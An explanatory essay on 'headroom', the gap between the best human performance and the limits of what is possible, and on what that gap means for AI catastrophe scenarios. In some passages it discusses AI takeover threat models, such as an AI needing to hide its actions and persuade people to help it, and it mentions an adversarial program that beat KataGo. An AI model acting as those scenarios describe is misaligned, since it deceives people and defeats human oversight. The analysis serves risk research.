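# How far human ability falls short of the limits in pathogen design, hacking, persuasion and manufacturing

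## What headroom is and why it matters for catastrophic risk

Headroom is the gap between the best that people now achieve at a task and the best performance possible. The term comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because many accounts of catastrophe assume that an advanced AI system would be far better than any person at something dangerous. Katja Grace (2022) pointed out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if the task leaves ample room above the human level, and tic-tac-toe, for example, leaves none. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) Grace knew of no settled answer to how much headroom exists in the domains that would matter in a conflict between AI systems and humanity, and guessed "a lot, but it isn't obvious".

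The limit of what is possible can mean either a hard limit or a practical ceiling. A hard limit is set by physics, mathematics or missing information, and no amount of skill can overcome it. A practical ceiling is the best anyone can do with a given amount of time, money, equipment and data, so it lies at or below the hard limit. The practical ceiling is more useful for judging danger because attackers have budgets and deadlines. It is also harder to find, since it moves whenever equipment gets better or cheaper.

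Four domains recur in catastrophe scenarios: persuasion, cyber offence (breaking into computer systems), pathogen design, and materials and manufacturing. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, helps explain why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He wrote that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. Cyber offence is one way to gain control of the physical systems. Manufacturing affects whether a system could do without human industry, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses nanotechnology as its standard example of how one could. Pathogen design is included because Vermeer's team judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The sections on these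 domains give published conclusions, leave out harmful methods, and cover pathogen design only through official and policy assessments.

### Tasks with little room and tasks with much

Grace described three kinds of task with little headroom. In the first, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. For example, no machine will win at tic-tac-toe more often than the best human players do. In the second, people already get most of the available value. Grace supposed that today's forks are 95% as good as forks can be. If so, a machine might improve the design more than twice as fast as people do, but it could never make a fork twice as good. In the third, improving performance quickly becomes intractable. Grace's example was forecasting the weather, a chaotic system in which small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. A task like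 this has little headroom because it is complex, so the lack of headroom is not limited to simple tasks.

People may also be far from a limit that is known to exist. Kaj Sotala makes this point about prediction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, while accepting that prediction has real limits. Nobody can forecast next year's storms, for example, but today's forecasts might reach a tenth or nine tenths as far ahead as is possible.

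On Grace's account, much headroom seems likely in contests, where the value of a skill depends on having more of it than the opponent. A superb prosecutor wins more cases until the defence hires someone equally good, and extra skill always helps. Grace noticed that headroom can mean two things here. A contest can leave plenty of room to beat people but no room to increase the total gain, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Room to beat people is the relevant kind for catastrophic risk, because the worry is that people will lose.

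Headroom is also likely where thinking time limits how fast a job gets done and doing it twice as fast is twice as good. Moving a large program from one programming language to another is mostly this kind of work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, cites a case in which AI moved a codebase of 500,000 lines in under two weeks. Grace's counterexample was medicine. A clinical trial takes as long as the patients take to respond, so it is a bottleneck, a step that limits the result however good the other steps are.

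Grace also included tasks that people do by very inefficient methods. Grace suggested that one could perhaps have predicted, before calculators existed, that they would do arithmetic much faster than people, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads and storing digits does not look inherently hard. Another group was tasks where perfect performance may, in theory, be far above anything yet seen. Chess, as measured by ratings, is a possible example.

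People disagree less about the easy examples than about which description fits most of the work that matters. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to end in disaster unless governments step in, hold that there is no ceiling at the human level. In *The Problem*, they note that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that computers can have vastly larger working memories than brains. They also cite the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. The hardware facts make it hard to believe that machines will stall at the human level in everything, but they don't show how much better the best possible persuader would be than a good one. AlphaGo Zero is evidence of headroom in quality, though in a game with fixed rules, where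 a system can play itself any number of times and always learn who won.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expected AI to far surpass people, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They thought many other tasks had a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people were already close to that minimum. Their two examples were forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest.

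Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from 2026, describes AI forecasters that beat both prediction markets and the stock market, and concludes that machines have now overtaken the best human forecasters. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Persuasion needs separate treatment, because that prediction concerned acts that leave the persuaded person worse off. But the forecasting case should make us less confident in arguments that infer a limit from the fact that nobody has done better, when only people have tried.

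### Compared with whom

Narayanan and Kapoor specifically compared AI with teams of trained people using simple automated tools. Predicting that AI would fail to beat an untrained individual would have been much bolder. The people a system is compared with are called the human baseline. They may be one person, an expert or an organised team, and a usable baseline states what tools and how much time they have. Headroom is measured from that baseline, so the amount of headroom depends on which baseline is used.

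AI models are most often compared with a single expert. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, for example, compares them with industry professionals on realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts shortly after the benchmark's release and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Such parity shows that a model matches one professional on one bounded task, but not how much better the task could be done or whether the model could do the work of the professional's whole firm.

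At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because otherwise the experts could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

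The gap between the expert and the team depends on the task. Grace imagined grading mathematics problems by difficulty. If several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve level 10 problems, then society as a whole cannot solve them either, and the first AI system to do so narrowly surpasses the best individual and all of humanity at once. Most large undertakings are different. Grace argued that human power comes mainly from societies and their shared knowledge, and a system somewhat better than the best engineer would still be far behind an engineering industry.

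People with AI tools are a third baseline, which rises as the tools improve. Grace gave the example of an AI agent that makes pictures. It would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use image generators. Narayanan and Kapoor went further and denied that there is any useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They made an exception for chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Genewein and colleagues considered using a situation like this to define superintelligence, so that a system would qualify once it did as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. They judged this a higher bar than their own definition, possibly a much higher one.

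A threat model states who or what could cause a harm, by what route, with which abilities and against which defences. The third baseline is usually the right one for a threat model, because the defenders will have tools too. An AI system that far outclasses the unaided security staff of 2020 may face staff who work with similar systems.

Published results are often too vague to support any of these comparisons. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. Giving people ten seconds per question would produce a different baseline from giving them an afternoon, and readers of most of these reports cannot tell which applied. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, asks developers to give human performance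 statistics and to note any differences between the tests given to people and to the model. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and supply another point of comparison.

### Dangers that need no headroom

Uplift is help that brings a less able person closer to the existing expert level. Nobody can improve on the best play at tic-tac-toe, but a six-year-old with a printed table of moves stops losing. Similarly, a dangerous field with no headroom could still become far more dangerous if a tool let thousands of people do what a few dozen experts can do today. Uplift and headroom also require different evidence. A study of uplift compares novices who have AI help with novices who do not. A study of headroom has to compare the best people with something better or with a calculated limit, so even a very large effect on novices does not show how much headroom there is.

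A quantity advantage comes from speed, low cost or many copies, without any single piece of work being better. Sotala reports a related distinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom between a speed superintelligence (a mind that thinks faster than people do), a collective superintelligence (many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system) and a quality superintelligence (a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter). Only a quality superintelligence has to do individual pieces of thinking better than people can.

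Digital systems get this sort of advantage almost automatically. Genewein and colleagues list faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying of a system and everything it has learned, and direct sharing of experience among copies. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, calls AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor." None of this requires a further breakthrough in what the best models can do.

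Making many attempts at a problem can look like greater skill from outside. If each attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, failures have no consequences and a success is easy to recognise, a person who has time for ten attempts will solve the problem a little under 10% of the time. A system that makes 500 attempts will solve it more than 99% of the time, though no single attempt is better than the person's. The advantage shrinks where a failed attempt raises an alarm, or where distinguishing a good answer from a bad one requires a slow experiment. How much quantity helps, and how much of it there will be, therefore have to be estimated separately for each domain. Grace argued in 2022 that the amount matters, because AI systems that add up to slightly more than one John von Neumann, the mathematician, probably cannot take over the world, while systems that add up to a million present-day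 civilisations probably can.

### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Even when the people, tools and time are fixed, headroom can look tiny or enormous depending on what one measures. A worker who gets 98% of steps right is two percentage points from perfect. But if a plan has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, that worker has about a 13% chance of finishing it (0.98^100). A worker who errs once in 10,000 steps finishes the same plan 99% of the time. The second worker is less than two percentage points more accurate per step but completes more than seven times as many plans.

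Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out the general rule. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a plan of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*t*. Turned around, the length of plan that a worker completes with probability *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). With *s* at one half, the rule gives these figures:

| Steps right | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Plan length at which the odds are even |
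|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,930 steps |

When accuracy per step is close to 100%, the length of plan a system can finish is almost exactly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. That length has no upper limit, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Gains that look smaller and smaller on a test of single steps can therefore be a steady exponential rise in the size of job a system can finish.

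The rule assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues used these assumptions only for illustration, then tested how language models depart from them. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, told it which words to look up, and asked it to keep a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Without reasoning before answering, even the best of that group had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned first did not have this problem, and the strongest of them in 2025, a version of GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps.

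Correcting mistakes reduces the headroom, so the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a colleague checks the work of the 98% worker and catches nine mistakes in ten before they do damage. The pair then gets 99.8% of steps right and finishes the 100-step plan about 82% of the time. The headroom on this plan is 87 points measured from the lone worker, but 18 points measured from the pair. How much of the gap checking can close depends on whether mistakes can be caught in time. An engineer can inspect a part before fitting it, but an intruder who has set off an alarm cannot undo it.

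## Upper limits set by physics, computation and predictability

The choice of scale matters less for the few tasks that have a known maximum to measure from. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, recalled that James Watt rated steam engines against draft horses, much as AI developers now rate models against people. Engines can also be rated against a theoretical limit. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature *T*₁ and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature *T*₂ can turn at most 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat into work. This is the Carnot limit, and it is one half for steam at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin. If an engine reaches 40% at those temperatures, a better design can add at most ten percentage points.

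The derivation needs an exact measure of performance (work per unit of heat), the engine's operating conditions (the two temperatures) and a law that applies to every possible engine. That law is the second law of thermodynamics: heat never flows from cold to hot unless something drives it. If an engine beat the limit, its output could drive an ideal engine in reverse, as a refrigerator, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot with no outside help. The second law rules this out, so no engine can beat the limit. The argument doesn't depend on how an engine works, so it also covers engines that nobody has invented.

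Claude Shannon's limit on how fast a noisy channel can carry messages reliably is another limit of this kind. Varshney and colleagues cite a scheme that comes within 0.0045 decibels of it, a difference of about 0.1% in signal power. No amount of intelligence could improve that scheme much. In other cases, such as reconstructing the evolutionary tree of life, theorists can calculate a limit but know no method that reaches it.

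Most tasks that depend on data about the world have no such theory. Statistics does define a lowest possible error for any prediction made from given information, but calculating it requires the true probabilities, which are usually what people are trying to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore had to rely on judgment when they put people close to this irreducible error in geopolitical forecasting. A limit on persuasion is even harder to establish, because nobody has formulated a law that applies to every possible persuader.

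### The list of fundamental limits

Genewein and colleagues collected the limits that would bind even a superintelligence, in six groups.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light caps how fast signals travel. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information in a finite space with finite energy. |
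| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms, economies or societies take as long as they take, unless someone can simulate them accurately. Large simulations take time as well. |
| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy rule out some logically possible arrangements of matter. The others still cost time, energy and materials to build. |
| Missing information | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement limit what anyone can predict or control. |
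| Complexity | Some problems may need more computing steps than any real machine can perform. |
| Logic | Some mathematical statements have no proof or disproof in a given formal system, and no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. |

They added that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about concrete feats such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. For example, the limits in the table don't establish whether a cure for ageing is possible.

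These limits are loose mainly because each isolates one constraint and assumes that everything else is perfect. The speed of light, for example, means that a signal from London to New York needs at least 19 milliseconds. That delay matters to some stock traders, but doubling the speed of light would barely help an intrusion that takes hours. Limits from complexity and logic are loose because they usually concern the hardest cases. Engineers routinely prove that a particular program stops, even though no program can decide this for every program. In practice, the first limits reached are probably missing information and the time that real processes take, but neither can be quantified until someone specifies the experiment or the measurement.

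Genewein and colleagues also describe an upper limit on intelligence itself. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a score that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent, provably gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of its surroundings, initially favours simpler ones, updates the odds as evidence arrives and chooses the actions with the best expected result. This limit is exact but of very little use for measuring headroom, because no computer can run AIXI and the proof covers only the average over all tasks. A specialised system may do better on any particular task, and we cannot use the score to measure how far the best bridge designer falls short of the best possible.

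### How much energy a computation needs

Landauer's bound, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, is a physical limit that we can compare with existing machines. A memory cell that might be in either of two states holds one bit. Erasing the bit forces the cell into one state whichever it was in before, which halves its number of possible states and so reduces its disorder. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder must increase by at least as much elsewhere, so the cell has to release heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

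Nvidia specifies a maximum power of 700 watts and about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, an AI chip from 2022. At those figures, the chip uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 250 million times Landauer's bound for a single bit. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but still far more than the bound.

The practical room for improvement may be much smaller than this 250-million-fold gap, because the bound is for erasing one bit and an operation on 16-bit numbers erases many. If it erased 1,000, to take an illustrative figure, the gap would shrink to 250,000-fold. Reliability also requires energy, since a switch that barely exceeded the bound would constantly flip by accident. However, the hard limit may be further away than the ratio suggests, because the bound covers only erasure, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it.

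The comparison shows that thermodynamics will not soon stop chips from becoming more efficient, but not whether anyone can build the better chips or what the extra computing would achieve. Suppose a task requires trying every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices. Each added choice doubles the work, so a computer 250,000 times as powerful can handle only about 18 more choices in the same time. In a task where results improve in proportion to computing, the same increase would improve them 250,000-fold.

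In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that physics allows machines to think much faster than people. One objection to MIRI's figure, that transistors are ten million times faster than neurons, is that a neuron does more than a transistor. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by supposing that it takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row to match one neural spike. A machine could then still think 10,000 times faster than a person, fitting more than a year of thinking into an hour. They offer this speed as a lower bound on one aspect of what physics allows, and it seems reasonable as a lower bound.

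### Forecasts and long plans

Missing information can be a harder barrier than energy or speed, as a simple model of weather forecasting shows. If any error in the forecast doubles every two days, an initial error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*, so it is useful for 2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting state divides *e* by ten, which adds 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Looking 60 days further ahead would take measurements about a billion times better.

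Intelligence cannot make up for the missing measurements, because the information is not in the data. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the model, since small disturbances tend to grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement adds fewer days than the one before. If each tenfold improvement added half as many days as the last, all possible improvements together would add less than two weeks. This assumes the forecaster's equations are perfect. Actual forecasters also lose accuracy through flawed equations and limited computing power, and better methods can recover that lost accuracy.

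Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, applied similar reasoning to plans in a 2022 essay. They accepted that AI would far surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. They asked whether an AI system with long-term goals of its own would defeat people who had AI tools for short-term work, which they defined as work that people can judge on its merits when it is finished, such as a program or the plan for a bridge. By contrast, nobody can confidently assess a company's strategy for the next decade until the company has carried it out. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

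Barak and Edelman expected the second firm to have little or no advantage from its chief executive. Events become more uncertain the further ahead one looks, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Skill helps most when forecasting moderately far ahead, and beyond that extra intelligence adds almost nothing. Barak and Edelman thought that economies and societies become unpredictable in this way because so many hard-to-predict people interact in them. They also cited the Swedish army's entrance examinations, in which men who went into engineering, law or medicine had scored higher than men who became chief executives or politicians, although chief executives and politicians earn more and make decisions with longer horizons.

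Their argument gives good reason to think that the best possible plan gets worse as the horizon lengthens, but much less reason to think that people already plan as well as possible. Headroom depends on the second claim. AI forecasters have since overtaken the best human ones, which suggests that people were short of the ceiling, at least on the questions forecasters usually answer.

Critics also disputed that chaos limits planning. In the standard mathematical picture, a chaotic system moves within fixed bounds, and eventually its starting point is of no use in predicting where it is. Wealth and technology have kept growing and may be far from any bound. A planner can try to increase both without foreseeing the events of any particular year. Barak replied that such trends are the predictable part of the future, which a simple rule captures about as well as a complicated one, and that the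 rest is noise. That seems right for an observer who wants to extend the trend, but it is less convincing for a participant who wants to grow faster than the trend, because nobody can learn how to do that from the rule.

The Swedish scores are also weak evidence. If becoming a chief executive takes luck and charisma as well as intelligence, few chief executives will be extremely intelligent, even if more intelligence always helps. And tests of Swedish recruits cannot show how much intelligence far above the human range would help.

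Even if everything Barak and Edelman said about chaos is right, an AI system that could not out-plan people over decades could still choose a short plan in a field where they grant it an advantage, such as hacking. This is the most important reply to them for catastrophic risk. Barak and Edelman answered that defenders would have the same kind of short-term tools. The dispute then depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a given gain in ability helps attackers compared with defenders, and the limits of forecasting do not settle that.

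### When a limit is only a conjecture

Many assumed limits on computation have never been proved, unlike Carnot's limit, which can be proved from a well-tested law. In October 2026, several of the most widely used of these limits were found not to exist.

The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a type of puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition names three variables and a wanted value for each, and is met if at least one of the three takes its wanted value. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods take fewer steps, but under ETH every method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number *c* above zero. A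 stronger version, SETH, also covers puzzles whose conditions name more variables. Under SETH, the number of steps needed by the best possible method would approach about 2^*n* as the conditions get longer.

Computer scientists used these assumptions to derive limits for many other problems. They relied on assumptions because unconditional limits for general models of computation are "far beyond current techniques," according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). Lance Fortnow defended the practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

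The reasons for believing these assumptions were weaker than their use might suggest. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed ETH and two similar conjectures. Many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which Gasarch did not count as mathematical evidence. There is a further reason to believe that 3-SAT has no fast method at all, because a fast method for 3-SAT would also give one for every problem in the huge class NP. Gasarch knew of no comparable theorem supporting ETH and doubted that one was possible.

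Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found a method on 16 October 2026 that beats the supposed floor of 2^(*cn*) steps. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In OpenAI's version, the exponent grows roughly like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). This becomes a smaller fraction of *n* as the puzzles grow, so it eventually drops below *cn* for every fixed *c* > 0. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

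Other conjectures were disproved in the same weeks. One was that no method could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992. Another was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points takes at least about *n*³ steps, and this can now be done in about *n*^2.9995. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) disproved a conjecture about finding tightly connected groups in generalised networks.

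These discoveries barely changed the practical limits. For a list of a billion numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. The refutation of ETH matters even less in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the better of the two versions of OpenAI's method differs from trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (a clause is a single condition). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory, the method just tries every possibility. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) also judges that the new algorithms are unlikely to be practical and have probably not made it much harder for quantum computers to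 beat ordinary ones.

Practical results can also improve while the theoretical limits stay the same. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow wrote that existing tools can often solve, or come close to solving, many of the NP-complete problems (the hardest in NP) that arise in practice, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns the hardest cases of unlimited size rather than typical cases of ordinary size. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) blames complexity theory for losing sight of this difference. When Jack Edmonds argued in 1965 that an algorithm was efficient, he meant roughly what the dictionary does, "adequate in operation or performance."

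A threat model that relies on a limit therefore needs to specify whether the limit is proved, conjectured or practical. A proved hard limit holds against any attacker, within the assumptions of the proof. A conjectured one holds until somebody finds a way around it, and the failure of many experts to find one is weaker evidence when a new kind of researcher starts looking. A practical ceiling can remain after the conjecture is disproved, and attackers can also get past it without disproving the conjecture. These distinctions matter for cyber offence because encryption also depends on unproved assumptions.

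It is still unknown whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve (the P versus NP question), and the new methods do not come near a fast solution to 3-SAT. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow pointed out that the limits derived from ETH and SETH have lost their support but may still be true. For example, the OpenAI result does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 assumption by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. It allows savings as small as the new ones, but rules out a running time whose exponent grows as the puzzle's length raised to a fixed power below one, such as its square root. Gasarch also suggested weaker replacements for the other conjectures, including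 a minimum of *n*^1.5 steps for the three-number problem.

The same autumn also brought a proven limit on how efficiently two square grids of numbers can be multiplied. For grids with *n* rows, the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. By October 2026 OpenAI had reduced the exponent to 2.25. Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that a few weeks without improvement would have been enough to suggest that 2.25 was the best possible, and that the idea of proving it had not come up. OpenAI then proved that any procedure restricted to adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so the exponent cannot be reduced further for such procedures. The question is still open for Boolean circuits, which work directly on the individual bits of a number, as computers can.

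## Estimates from measured performance: games, text prediction, mathematics and forecasting

Few tasks have a known theoretical limit, so most estimates of headroom start from measured performance. Researchers use four main methods. They compare people with perfect play, measure how far machines improve after passing people, extend a flattening curve to the level it seems to approach, or use the gap between ordinary and excellent people as a yardstick. These methods are easiest to test in games, because games have fixed rules and clear results.

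### Chess, draughts and Go

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating scale that chess players use. If player A has a rating of *R*_A and player B has a rating of *R*_B, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. When A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of 800 points gives about 99%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the scale has no built-in top. To place perfect play on it, one would need to know how a perfect player would score against players with known ratings.

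Programmers have built databases that give the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. The program works backwards from checkmate, marking every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing more to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

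Strong players fell well short of these databases in some endings. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne, playing a queen against a rook, failed to beat Ken Thompson's database within the 50 moves that the rules allow, although experts regarded the ending as a routine win. He studied the ending, tried again and succeeded on the fiftieth move. In the 1980s Thompson used a database to show that two bishops can generally beat a lone knight, contrary to what players had believed for more than a century, though the win may take 66 moves.

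This method works only for solved tasks, and chess is solved only for positions with seven or fewer pieces, while a game starts with 32. It can also exaggerate how far experts fall short of perfect play, because people write about the endings where experts go wrong, and grandmasters play many common endings without a mistake.

Estimates for the whole game of chess rely on extrapolation. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a strong chess engine to measure how much players of different ratings lose through their errors, then fitted a line and extended it to zero error. Such estimates put perfect play at a rating of very roughly 3,400 to 3,600. The highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the Elo formula, a player with that rating has an expected score of about 5% against a player rated 3,400 and under 2% against one rated 3,600.

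Yet the best engines already have ratings above 3,600 on lists that rate engines against each other, though this does not mean they have surpassed perfect play. Engines rarely play people, so the engine and human rating scales have drifted apart. A line fitted to human errors also may not hold so far outside the human range.

A perfect player may not have a fixed rating. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, and an opponent makes a losing mistake in a share *q* of games, the perfect player wins those games and draws the rest, scoring (1 + *q*)/2 per game on average. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀((1 + *q*)/(1 − *q*)) points, which is about 512 points over an opponent who errs in 90% of games but about 35 over one who errs in 10%. The lead also depends on style. A player who picks any move that keeps the draw is perfect in theory,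 but an engine that sets traps will win more often against people.

The best human play is much closer to perfect in draughts (checkers) than in chess. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost only about seven games in 45 years, two of them to Schaeffer's program Chinook, so he had almost no room to improve.

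Where nobody has computed perfect play, the usual evidence of how far people fall short of it is how much machines improve after they pass people. In Go, DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 100 games to none. Results like this give a minimum for the gap between human and perfect play, since a later program may be better still. If programs stop improving, they may have reached perfect play or only the limit of their method.

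Ratings also reduce strength to a single number, which can hide large weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that far outplays people. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Its tactics were simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, could use them to beat a KataGo-based program in 14 games out of 15.

### The range of human ability as a yardstick

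The fourth method starts from the observation that human brains perform very differently despite being nearly identical in design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives several examples. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of scientific laboratories found that the most productive researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. The argument is that if small biological differences have such large effects, a mind with a different design might perform much better.

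AI Impacts drew no such conclusion, because variation between people may mostly reflect things going wrong, such as the new harmful mutations that arise in every generation. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that does not mean adding a part would make it better. Fast and slow runners also have bodies of nearly the same design, and the fastest cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, but we cannot infer from this how fast a leg could move.

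The human record also depends on how many people have tried. If ability followed a bell curve, the best person in a million would be about 4.75 standard deviations above average and the best in a billion about 6. A thousandfold increase in the number of people would therefore raise the record by only about 1.25 standard deviations. Records would rise very slowly even if they were still far below the limit.

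The time programs take to go from amateur to world-class play is a poor guide to how far the best humans are from the limit. According to AI Impacts, it was roughly forty years in both chess and draughts, so by this measure the human range was about equally wide in the two games. But the best draughts player could hardly have played better, while chess programs kept improving for decades after passing the world champion.

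### Predicting text

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives each possible next token a probability. The scorer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to "chocolate", does the same for every other token in the text and averages the results. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

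*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

Perplexity is e^*L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The loss cannot fall to zero, because the same text can continue in more than one way. After "I really like", for example, the next word might be "chocolate" or "music". If the true probabilities have entropy *H*, the expected loss is *H* plus a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so no one who sees the same preceding text can achieve an expected loss below *H*. *H* is the irreducible entropy of the text, and the headroom is *L* − *H*, but nobody knows *H*.

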